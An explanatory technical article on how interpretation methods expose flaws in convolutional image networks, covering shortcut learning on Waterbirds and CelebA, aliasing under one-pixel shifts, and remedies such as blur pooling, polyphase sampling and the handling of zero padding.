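# Flaws of convolutional networks exposed by interpretation, and how far the proposed corrections help

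## What is a convolutional network, and how can interpretation show that something is wrong with it?

A convolutional network is an image model that applies the same small filters at every position, layer after layer, and outputs a score for each class. Researchers used such networks to read handwritten characters in the 1990s. They became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012, when one had an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*).

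A convolutional network can score well on a test for bad reasons. Researchers who looked inside these networks, or altered images and watched how the answers changed, have found some that rely on surface texture, on the background behind an animal, or on the markers that hospitals put on X-rays. They have also found layers that lose or distort information before it reaches the classifier. Other researchers have disputed several of these diagnoses, and it is often unclear whether a proposed correction changes what a network does or only how its explanation looks.

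### How a filter slides over an image

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with two dark columns (value 0) and a bright right-hand column (value 1), the output is 3. This filter responds to a vertical edge anywhere in the image, because its numbers stay the same at every position.

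The grid of outputs is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and each filter in the next layer runs over all of them. Between layers, a function called the rectifier, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero.

*Stride* is the distance the filter moves at each step. With a stride of 2, it skips every other position, which gives the same result as computing all the outputs and discarding half of them along each axis. *Padding* is a border of zeros around the image. Without it, the feature maps shrink. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 filters turn a 240×240 image into a 200×200 map, a loss of 30% of the area. *Pooling* replaces each small window of a feature map with one number, usually the largest in the window, so the output doesn't change when a feature moves slightly within its window.

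For an input i pixels wide, a filter k wide, padding p on each side and stride s, the output has ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. When the division isn't exact, the filter can miss pixels at the edge of the input. For example, a filter 3 wide with stride 2 and no padding gives two outputs for a row of either five or six pixels, and the sixth pixel is never used.

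The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. One layer of 3×3 filters gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and a second such layer widens it to 5, or to 7 if the first layer has a stride of 2. Each layer with filters k pixels wide adds (k − 1) times the product of all the strides before it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) reports widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. Input images are commonly 224 pixels wide, so the whole image can affect a late unit in ResNet-50, although pixels near the centre of the unit's receptive field carry more weight. A unit whose position in the last feature map matches that of a bird may therefore also be affected by the lake around it.

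After the convolutional layers, older designs have a few fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer. A final function, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### What ordinary training rewards

Nobody writes the filters by hand. Training starts from random numbers, or from the filters of an earlier network, and compares the network's answers with the correct labels. A loss function puts a number on each error, and the quantity to minimise is the average over all n training images:

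C = (1/n) × Σ L(answer for image i, label of image i)

The procedure computes how C would change with each weight in the network, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers C, and repeats (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018, *How convolutional neural networks see the world*). This is ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation.

The formula contains images and labels but no term for the reasons for a label. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a filter that responds to ripples lowers the average loss, as does a filter for webbed feet. When several cues predict the label, networks tend to use the ones that are easy to fit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) discusses this tendency as "simplicity bias". A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data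 but is not a valid reason for it.

Researchers call a model a *Clever Hans predictor* if it scores well in tests because it uses a shortcut that works in both the training data and the tests. The name comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse succeeded only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer, because it was responding to small, involuntary movements that people made as the taps reached the right number. Earlier demonstrations had gone well because they had all included such a person.

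### Pictures of what a filter responds to

The most direct way to look inside a network is to find what activates a given unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for whole classes. They froze the weights of a trained network, started from a blank image, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the score of one class, with a penalty on large pixel values. They maximised the raw score rather than the softmax probability, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The result is a synthetic image of what the network associates with the class. Qin and colleagues point out that such images tend to look unrealistic and are hard to interpret in the deeper layers. The researcher also chooses the constraints that make the images legible.

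Zeiler and Fergus used real images to study what each feature map responds to. They kept one activation in a feature map, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, using a record of which position had the largest value in each pooling window. For each feature map, they showed the projections of the nine strongest activations next to the image patches that had caused them. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects. The nine patches for one fifth-layer map appeared to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

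A grass detector is not in itself a flaw, because the network may hardly use it when choosing a class. In one photograph of a car from the same study, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer, so it describes one decision rather than one filter. In the oldest method, which needs no access to the network's internals, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model locates objects rather than relying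 only on their surroundings. This conclusion rests on three examples, and later sections will give reasons to doubt that it holds generally.

Occlusion is easy to understand, but it has limitations. If either of two cues is enough for the network to reach its answer, covering one changes little, so both look unimportant. The network was also not trained on images with grey squares, so the square itself may cause part of the drop. Occlusion also requires a full run of the network for each position of the square.

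Gradients take far less computation. Near a given image, a network's class score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and one backward pass gives all the weights. Simonyan and colleagues measured each pixel's importance by the size of its weight, using the largest of the three colour channels. The resulting map shows how sensitive the score is to a slight change in each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a score equals 3a + b, and in the present image a is 0 and b is 5. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks higher even though b supplied the whole score.

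Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moves the question up to the last convolutional layer, where feature maps still have a spatial layout but already respond to things like object parts. It has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in every feature map, and average it within each map. The average is that map's weight for the class.
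2. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Set negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

The output is coarse. For VGG-16 it is a 14×14 grid, so each cell covers a patch of 16×16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. But it distinguishes between classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each highlight the correct animal, while some of the finer-grained methods gave nearly identical pictures for both. It also resembled the occlusion map for the same image and took a small fraction of the computation.

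Selvaraju and colleagues also drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with the true positions of objects in ImageNet. The error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps from the same network. This kind of test can mislead, because a map scores well by highlighting the object, but when a network is using a shortcut, an accurate map should highlight something else.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back down the network. The score is the relevance of the output unit. Each unit then shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, where a contribution is the input's activation times the weight of the connection. Write z(j,k) for the contribution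 of input j to unit k:

R(j) = Σₖ [ z(j,k) / Σᵢ z(i,k) ] × R(k)

Suppose a unit has relevance 8 and two inputs, with contributions of 3 and 1. The first input makes up three quarters of the total contribution of 4, so it receives three quarters of the relevance, which is 6, and the second receives 2. The relevance can differ from the total contribution because relevance measures the unit's part in the final score, while the total contribution is the unit's own value before the rectifier, leaving out any bias. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. Repeating the rule down to the pixels gives a map whose values add up to the class score, provided that the layers have no bias terms, as the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes.

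The plain rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If the two contributions are instead 3 and −2.9, they add up to 0.1, and the inputs receive 240 and −232. The total is still 8, but the map is now mostly noise. Practitioners therefore use variants of the rule, several of which *EVO-LRP* (2025) writes out. One adds a small constant to the denominator, which limits how large the values get but loses some relevance. Another handles positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user set the balance between them. Practitioners often combine rules, using one for the layers near the output and another for the convolutional layers below.

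So the relevance map for a decision depends on the choice of rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, adds that under certain rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

All of these maps also indicate only which part of an image the network uses, not which features of that part. A map that highlights a bird doesn't show whether the network uses the bird's outline or the texture of its feathers.

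### Controlled changes to the image

Pfungst did not discover how the horse managed by watching it more closely. He changed one circumstance at a time, for instance whether the questioner knew the answer, and kept the rest as it was. The same method works on networks. If the bird stays the same, the background changes from forest to lake, and the answer flips, then the answer depended on the background. An attribution map can suggest that hypothesis, but the altered image tests it. (Occlusion maps belong to both families, being attribution maps built out of many small controlled changes.)

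Some tests make generic changes to an image. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and found that the network's output was stable under shifts and changes of size, but generally not under rotation. Other tests change a cue that the model is suspected of using. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) removed the backgrounds from a set of bird pictures, only in the test images, to see how well a trained model performed without them. To make a *counterfactual image*, an algorithm instead searches for the smallest change that makes the model switch its answer, and the researcher inspects what changed.

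It is hard to change only one thing in an image. Cutting out a bird leaves an edge, and a blank background is unlike anything in the training set. If accuracy drops on such images, the network may have relied on the scenery, or it may handle blank backgrounds badly. Swapping one natural background for another is a cleaner comparison.

### Flaws of architecture and flaws of learned strategy

These tools have turned up two sorts of trouble, which call for different repairs.

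An architectural flaw loses or distorts information regardless of the training data. The pixel that a stride of 2 never reaches is a small example. Zeiler and Fergus found a larger one in the network that had won the 2012 contest. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail with little in between, and the pictures of its second layer contained aliasing, the false coarse patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too sparsely. They blamed the first layer's stride of 4, so they cut it to 2 and also shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7. This removed the patterns from the pictures and improved classification, which is stronger evidence of a real flaw than cleaner pictures alone. But because they made both changes together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stride.

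A flaw in the strategy a network learns is called a shortcut. Information about the bird reaches the last layer intact, but the network gives weight to something else. Delzer and Bender list well-known cases, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by snow. The architecture of those networks does not force such strategies on them. The same architecture trained on pictures without the tag could not learn to rely on it, whereas a stride that skips pixels will skip them in any dataset.

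The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an architecture can make some cues easier to learn than others, but researchers can use it to decide where to look first.

### Why average accuracy hides a shortcut

A test set usually does not reveal that a network relies on the wrong features, because people tend to make test sets by setting aside part of the collection that the training images come from, so the test images contain the same tags and snow.

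The Waterbirds dataset makes the problem easy to measure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set, they placed 95% of the birds of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still tests on the dataset.

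A *group* is all images with the same label and the same value of the shortcut, so Waterbirds has four. The counts below come from Chakraborty and colleagues, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the same numbers for the training set. The last column is deduced for an imaginary model that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water.

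| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

The four training groups total 4,795 images. The background-only model classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of them correctly, or 95.0%. It would look like a good bird classifier on any test set with the same mixture, even though it uses no information about the birds themselves.

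Two other measures expose it. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, here 0%. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the groups' accuracies, with each group counted equally, here 50%, which is no better than chance. Ordinary average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a model could fail on every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

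The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The background-only model would classify 50% of these test images correctly. But Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy that weights each group by its share of the training set, which brings the model back to 95%. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if they are weighted the same way.

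Real networks fall between the imaginary model and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images and trained it in the ordinary way. After 300 passes through the data, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average is above the 95% possible from the background alone, so the network must have used something about the birds themselves, but in its worst group it was only modestly better than chance. After a single pass, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, very close to what a model using only the background would score.

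The fully trained network also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so checking its training errors would not have revealed the problem. The size of the gap depends on the details of training. Chakraborty and colleagues list 98.1% and 76.8% for the same architecture, again with ordinary training.

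The pattern also appears in ordinary photographs, not just in artificial images with pasted birds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 41.1%.

A low worst-group score does not by itself identify the cause. Waterbirds on land belong to both the rarer class and the rarer pairing of bird and background, so a network biased towards "landbird" in unclear cases would also do badly on them. Comparing them with waterbirds on water is fairer, because the label is the same and only the background differs. Worst-group accuracy also cannot be computed until someone has suspected the background and labelled it in every test image, so it cannot detect a shortcut that nobody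 has thought of.

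## Why can moving an image by one pixel change the answer, and does redesign prevent it?

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was an early case in which pictures of filters led to a better design. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's stride from 4 to 2 and its filters from 11×11 to 7×7, which left fewer "dead" filters in that layer. On ImageNet's validation images, the new network's top answer was wrong 38.4% of the time, compared with 40.5% for their own copy of AlexNet. The correct class was missing from the top five answers 16.5% of the time, compared with 18.1%.

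Some of this gain may have nothing to do with aliasing, because the new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and fuller connections in layers 3 to 5. When Zeiler and Fergus gave layers 3 to 5 more filters, a change they had not based on any picture, the top-five error fell again, to 16.0%. The smaller stride also means the first layer does about 1.6 times as many multiplications, because it computes four times as many positions with 40% as many multiplications at each.

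### Why sampling makes position matter

Stripes give a simple example of aliasing. Suppose a row of a feature map contains the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A stride of 2 keeps only the 0s or only the 1s, depending on where it starts. The stripes become a uniform area, and moving the image by one pixel turns that area from dark to bright. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films when the camera takes too few frames per turn.

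By the sampling theorem, a repeating pattern needs at least two samples per repeat. A stride of 2 therefore cannot preserve patterns that repeat in fewer than four pixels, which instead appear as coarser patterns that were never in the image.

Convolution alone does not cause this problem. With a stride of 1, shifting the image shifts every feature map by the same amount, a property known as *equivariance*. Many networks then average each feature map over all positions before they classify, which is called global average pooling. An average does not depend on where things are, so the answer would be *invariant*, meaning that it would stay the same wherever the object was. (Padding at the borders complicates this, as the next section explains.)

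Stride breaks this chain. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example. Max pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one position, with the value that falls off one end moved to the other, pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the content of the row is the same.

Max pooling with a stride of 2 is really two operations. The first takes the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second keeps every other value, and this is where the trouble arises. Let T be the total of all the values and D the total of the odd-numbered ones minus the total of the even-numbered ones. The two possible samples then have the totals

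(T + D)/2 and (T − D)/2

Here T is 6 and D is −2, so the totals are 2 and 4. D measures the finest detail in the row, which alternates from one position to the next. If D were zero, both samples would have the same average.

The problem gets worse with depth. Zhang found that the layers of a VGG network were perfectly equivariant to shifts up to the first pooling step. After it, they were equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, and each later pooling step doubled that spacing. VGG pools five times, so by the end equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or 1 in 1,024 of all possible shifts.

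### How often the answer changes

Zeiler and Fergus found that their network's output was stable when they shifted five photographs. Azulay and Weiss (2018) got a different result from a larger test in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They shifted each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the top answer changed in several widely used networks.

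The share of images whose answer changed depended strongly on how Azulay and Weiss presented them. In one test, they cut a square out of the photograph and moved the square by one pixel diagonally. The answer changed for 14% of images with one version of ResNet-50 and for 6% with another, from a different software library. In another test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placed it on a black canvas 224 pixels wide. Moving it by one pixel then changed the answers of the same two networks for 29% and 20% of images. The 30% figure that later papers often quote comes from this harder test. Even so, Azulay and Weiss applied the same shift to every image rather than searching for one that would fool the network, and a person could not tell the two versions apart.

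Training these networks on randomly placed crops of each photograph did not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn stability only for pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are close-ups with the face in the middle. To test this, they measured how similar each test image was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most similar images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least similar, even though the test used the same kind of crops as training.

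So the architecture makes the flaw possible, and the training data determine which images it affects. Testing on typical photographs will understate the flaw.

### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Early networks did this in effect, because they pooled by averaging. Designers then moved to max pooling because it gave higher accuracy, and treated blurring and max pooling as alternatives. Zhang combined them by taking the maximum around each position, blurring the result, and then subsampling.

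In the example, the maximum at every position was 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. A blur that replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, turns this row into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every other value now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75 throughout. These two results still differ, but much less than before, and their averages are equal because this blur removes the alternating detail D completely.

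Zhang measured *consistency*, the probability that a network gives the same top answer for two different shifts of one image. On ImageNet, a blur five pixels wide raised the consistency of ResNet-50 from 89.20% to 91.31%, removing about a fifth of the disagreements, and raised its accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%. ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, reached a consistency of only 89.81% without the blur. For ResNet-18, the blur raised consistency from 85.11% to 88.25% and accuracy from 69.74% to 71.38%. The gain in accuracy was a surprise because blurring discards information.

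AlexNet's consistency also rose, from 78.18% to 82.51%, but its accuracy hardly changed. Zhang had not modified its first layer, which Zeiler and Fergus blamed for aliasing, because evaluating a stride-4 layer at every position would have required too much computation. Zhang also left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unchanged.

The blur adds less when the network has already trained on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes, a VGG network that had never trained on shifted images had a consistency of 88.1%. A blur seven pixels wide raised this to 98.1%. Training on shifted images without any blur reached 96.6%, and combining the two reached 98.8% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. When Zhang allowed training to adjust the weights of a five-pixel blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. This is unsurprising, since the loss function rewards correct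 labels and has no term for stability.

The widest blur made a forward pass 12.3% slower, a modest increase in computing time. Too much blur can also remove useful detail. In a network that generates pictures of building façades, shifting the input horizontally changed the number of bars in a window. Blurring fixed this, but the strongest blurs also degraded the pictures.

In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on Zhang's blurred networks. With small photographs on a black canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the rectifier, which can create new fine detail after the blur has removed the old. In the example above, suppose the next layer subtracts 0.75 from each value and sets negative results to zero. The first row becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the averages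 differ again. A better blur does not solve this, because the two samples will still have different values, which the rectifier will treat differently.

### Letting the image choose the sampling grid

Removing subsampling altogether is one certain fix. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without strides on CIFAR-10, and its answers did not change under any shift, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%. This approach is impractical for larger images. Zhang estimates that replacing strides with dense computation multiplies the work by 4 in the second block of a VGG network and by 256 in the fifth.

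Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, keep the stride but drop the fixed starting point. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, has three steps:

1. Split the feature map into all the samples that the stride allows. With a stride of 2 there are four, one for each combination of odd or even row and odd or even column.
2. Square the values in each sample and add them up over all channels.
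3. Keep the sample with the largest total.

A shift moves pixels from one grid to another but changes only the samples' order and position, so the rule picks the same content every time. In the one-dimensional example, the two candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with totals of 2 and 4, so the method keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 whether or not the row has moved. The rectifier then receives the same values in both cases, so its outputs also have the same values.

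On ImageNet, the method raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 80.39% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%. The best blur in the same comparison reached a consistency of 87.88%. Even an untrained network with polyphase sampling was fully consistent, so the property comes from the architecture and not from the data. (The accuracies are lower than Zhang's for the same architecture partly because these networks did not train on shifted images.)

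However, the 100% applies to wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture come back on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters at one edge and some is lost at the other. Chaman and Dokmanić also tested this kind of shift, using slightly different crops of each image and networks with ordinary zero padding. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 follow, with accuracies taken from the networks in the wrap-around test.

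| Sampling method | Consistency, wrap-around shifts | Consistency, shifted crops | Accuracy, unshifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 90.88% | 90.81% | 91.96% |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 98.19% | 95.13% | 94.28% |
| Polyphase | 100% | 95.12% | 93.97% |
| Polyphase with the same blur | 100% | 96.25% | 94.48% |

Polyphase sampling alone beat the blur by nearly two points when nothing entered or left the picture, but it did no better with shifted crops. The third column, which is the relevant one for photographs from a moving camera, suggests that each redesign removes roughly half of the disagreements.

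Perfect consistency is also little evidence that the answers are right. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, the polyphase network remained 100% consistent, but its accuracy was 44.79%. As *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) points out, a network that always outputs zero is perfectly shift-invariant. That paper replaces the largest-total rule with one the network learns from data.

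In tasks that need locations, such as outlining an object, the output must move by the same amount as the image. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) notes that the output of a polyphase layer moves when the image does, but by an amount that depends on which grid the layer chose. The remedy is to record the chosen grid and put the values back on it when enlarging the map. This leaves zeros between the values, which creates new aliasing, according to *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025).

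### Normalisation layers and newer designs

Even a perfect rule for choosing the sampling grid handles only whole-pixel shifts. If a camera moves by half a pixel, every value in the picture changes, and no choice of grid can restore the old ones. Stability under such movements requires that no layer create detail too fine for the sampling grid to represent, and layers other than strided ones and rectifiers can also create it.

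In *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025) examined normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range during training. A typical normalisation layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Scanvic and colleagues proved that whole-pixel shifts pass through correctly only if the learned scale and offset are the same at every position. For sub-pixel shifts, the standard deviation must also be computed over all positions in the map.

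Batch normalisation, the usual choice in convolutional networks, meets both conditions. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, fails the second because it divides the values at each position by the spread of the channels at that position alone. This divisor varies across the picture, so dividing by it amounts to multiplying two varying patterns, which can produce finer detail than either contains.

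The researchers confirmed the prediction on feature maps that a ResNet-18 produced from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared shifting before the layer with shifting after it, using a distance that is zero when the order makes no difference. For sub-pixel shifts, the distance was about 0.0000013 with batch normalisation and 0.0024 with ConvNeXt's normalisation. A third type, which learns a separate scale for each position, gave about 0.5 for both kinds of shift, although they drew some of those scales at random instead of training them. The ConvNeXt error is small, and the researchers tested the layers in isolation, so it is unclear how often the error would change a network's answer.

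Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to one another, have similar problems. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes itself as the first work to address sub-pixel shifts in these models.

Another approach aims to reduce aliasing through training. *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the aliasing in a strided layer with one-dimensional filters. For each filter, the formula measures the overlap between its response at one frequency and its response at the frequencies that the stride confuses with it, then adds up the results across all the filters. The filters' errors can therefore cancel, and the paper proposes two training penalties that push the total towards zero. These penalties are meant to improve numerical stability, but a numerically stable layer can still be sensitive to shifts. For example, if one filter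 copies the odd pixels and another copies the even ones, no information is lost and the aliasing terms cancel, but a one-pixel shift swaps the two outputs.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) combines blurring with an adaptive starting point. Its layer finds the largest value in a feature map and makes that position the origin. It then describes the map as a sum of smooth wave patterns around the origin and rebuilds a smaller map from those patterns, whose smoothness acts as a blur. When the image moves, the origin moves with it, so the description stays the same.

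This design was also 100% consistent on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy with ResNet-18 was 95.54%, compared with 94.48% for polyphase sampling with a blur. With ResNet-20, accuracy did not improve (91.72% and 91.75%). The averages that Singh and colleagues list for the older methods match those of Chaman and Dokmanić to the second decimal, so the one-point advantage may partly reflect different training runs. Singh and colleagues' proof covers only wrap-around shifts. The sampling step took 2.71 milliseconds, ten times as long as max pooling (0.27). Polyphase sampling took 2.56 milliseconds and blurring took 0.41.

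Adding global average pooling is a simpler change that helps older networks whose final layers are fully connected. Such layers have a separate weight for each position, so they can react to a shift even if everything before them is equivariant. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added this pooling at several depths of VGG-16 and tested it on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average loss of accuracy compared with the centred image fell from 0.09 to 0.05, while overall accuracy stayed at about 64%. In a small test on handwritten digits, accuracy still rose and fell with the size of the shift, peaking at multiples of the pooling window. This pattern comes from the sampling problem, which averaging at the end cannot undo.

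### Grid patterns in explanations

Aliasing can also spoil the pictures that researchers use to inspect a network. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, ran into this with a type of network that produces its own attribution maps. In a B-cos network, the output of a unit depends on how closely its input x matches its weights w, which the unit first scales to length 1:

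output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

With B set to 2, an input at an angle of 60° to the weights has a cosine of 0.5, so it produces half the output of an ordinary weighted sum. For any one image, the whole network is then equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Each pixel contributes its value times its weight, and the contributions shown in the map add up exactly to the network's output.

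On chest X-rays, these maps had a conspicuous grid across them. A stride can cause such a grid. When filters 3 pixels wide move in steps of 2, neighbouring positions overlap at every other pixel. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under four filter positions, some under two and some under only one, so some have more chances to contribute than others. Sampling with the 1, 2, 1 blur evens this out along each axis, because every pixel then has a total weight of 2, either all from one position or 1 from each of two.

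The grid therefore came from the network itself, which weighted neighbouring pixels unevenly. Smoothing the finished map would only have hidden this. Arya and colleagues instead changed the network, replacing each stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution and a separate sampling step that used either Zhang's blur or a method called ASAP. ASAP converts the feature map into frequencies, removes those above the sampling limit, and converts the rest back.

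Both versions removed the visible grid and made the maps cleaner in every case, but whether the maps pointed to the disease more accurately depended on the network and the measure. On a set of X-rays in which boxes mark the signs of pneumonia, the overlap between the highlighted areas and the boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10% for ResNet-50, but the share of the positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to between 20% and 21%. For a larger ConvNeXt network, both measures improved, although the overlap only reached about 2%.

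The effect on diagnosis was also mixed. In the pneumonia test, the accuracy of the B-cos ResNet-50 fell from 80.5% to between 79% and 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 83.5% but detected only 50.6% of the pneumonia cases, while the B-cos versions detected at least 74.8%. On a second set of X-rays, with 14 kinds of abnormality, the larger ConvNeXt detected 44.8% of the findings with its grid in place, 40.7% after the change to blurring, and 31.5% with ASAP.

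## Why do some networks miss objects at certain positions?

The border of zeros that most networks add around their feature maps can also make their output depend on an object's position. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in a publicly available traffic-light detector. The detector found a small but clearly visible light in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next. The main difference was that the light had moved slightly up or down in the picture as the car drove forward.

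### How a blank image exposed the cause

The detector uses the 512 feature maps of its 11th convolutional layer to detect small objects. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged each filter's map over all the test images. Some of the averages made sense, such as one from a filter that was most active over the road. But the averages also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

The researchers then gave the network a blank input of zeros, so that any pattern in the maps had to come from the network itself. The first layer's average map was uniform. The second layer's map was uniform except for a frame one pixel wide, which was weaker than the interior on the left side and stronger on the other three. The frame grew thicker with each layer, and around the eighth layer it began to spread inwards as lines like those in the road scenes.

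Zero padding produces this frame. In the first layer, the padding has no effect because the input is also zero. But each layer adds a constant, the bias, to its outputs, so the next layer may receive a uniform map of, say, 0.5 with zeros around it. A 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1 then outputs 4.5 in the middle of the map, 3 along the edges and 2 in the corners. The filter has responded to an edge that isn't in the picture, and later layers spread the difference further inward.

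At each of 45×80 positions, the detector computes a score for "traffic light" and one for "background". On the blank input, a band near the top of the frame had unusually high background scores and low traffic-light scores. A clearly visible traffic light inside this band scored only 7%, far below the threshold for a detection. Shifting the image up or down moved the light out of the band and gave it a high score. In a controlled test that placed a light at one position after another, the detector failed exactly where the band was, which supports the diagnosis drawn from pictures of feature maps.

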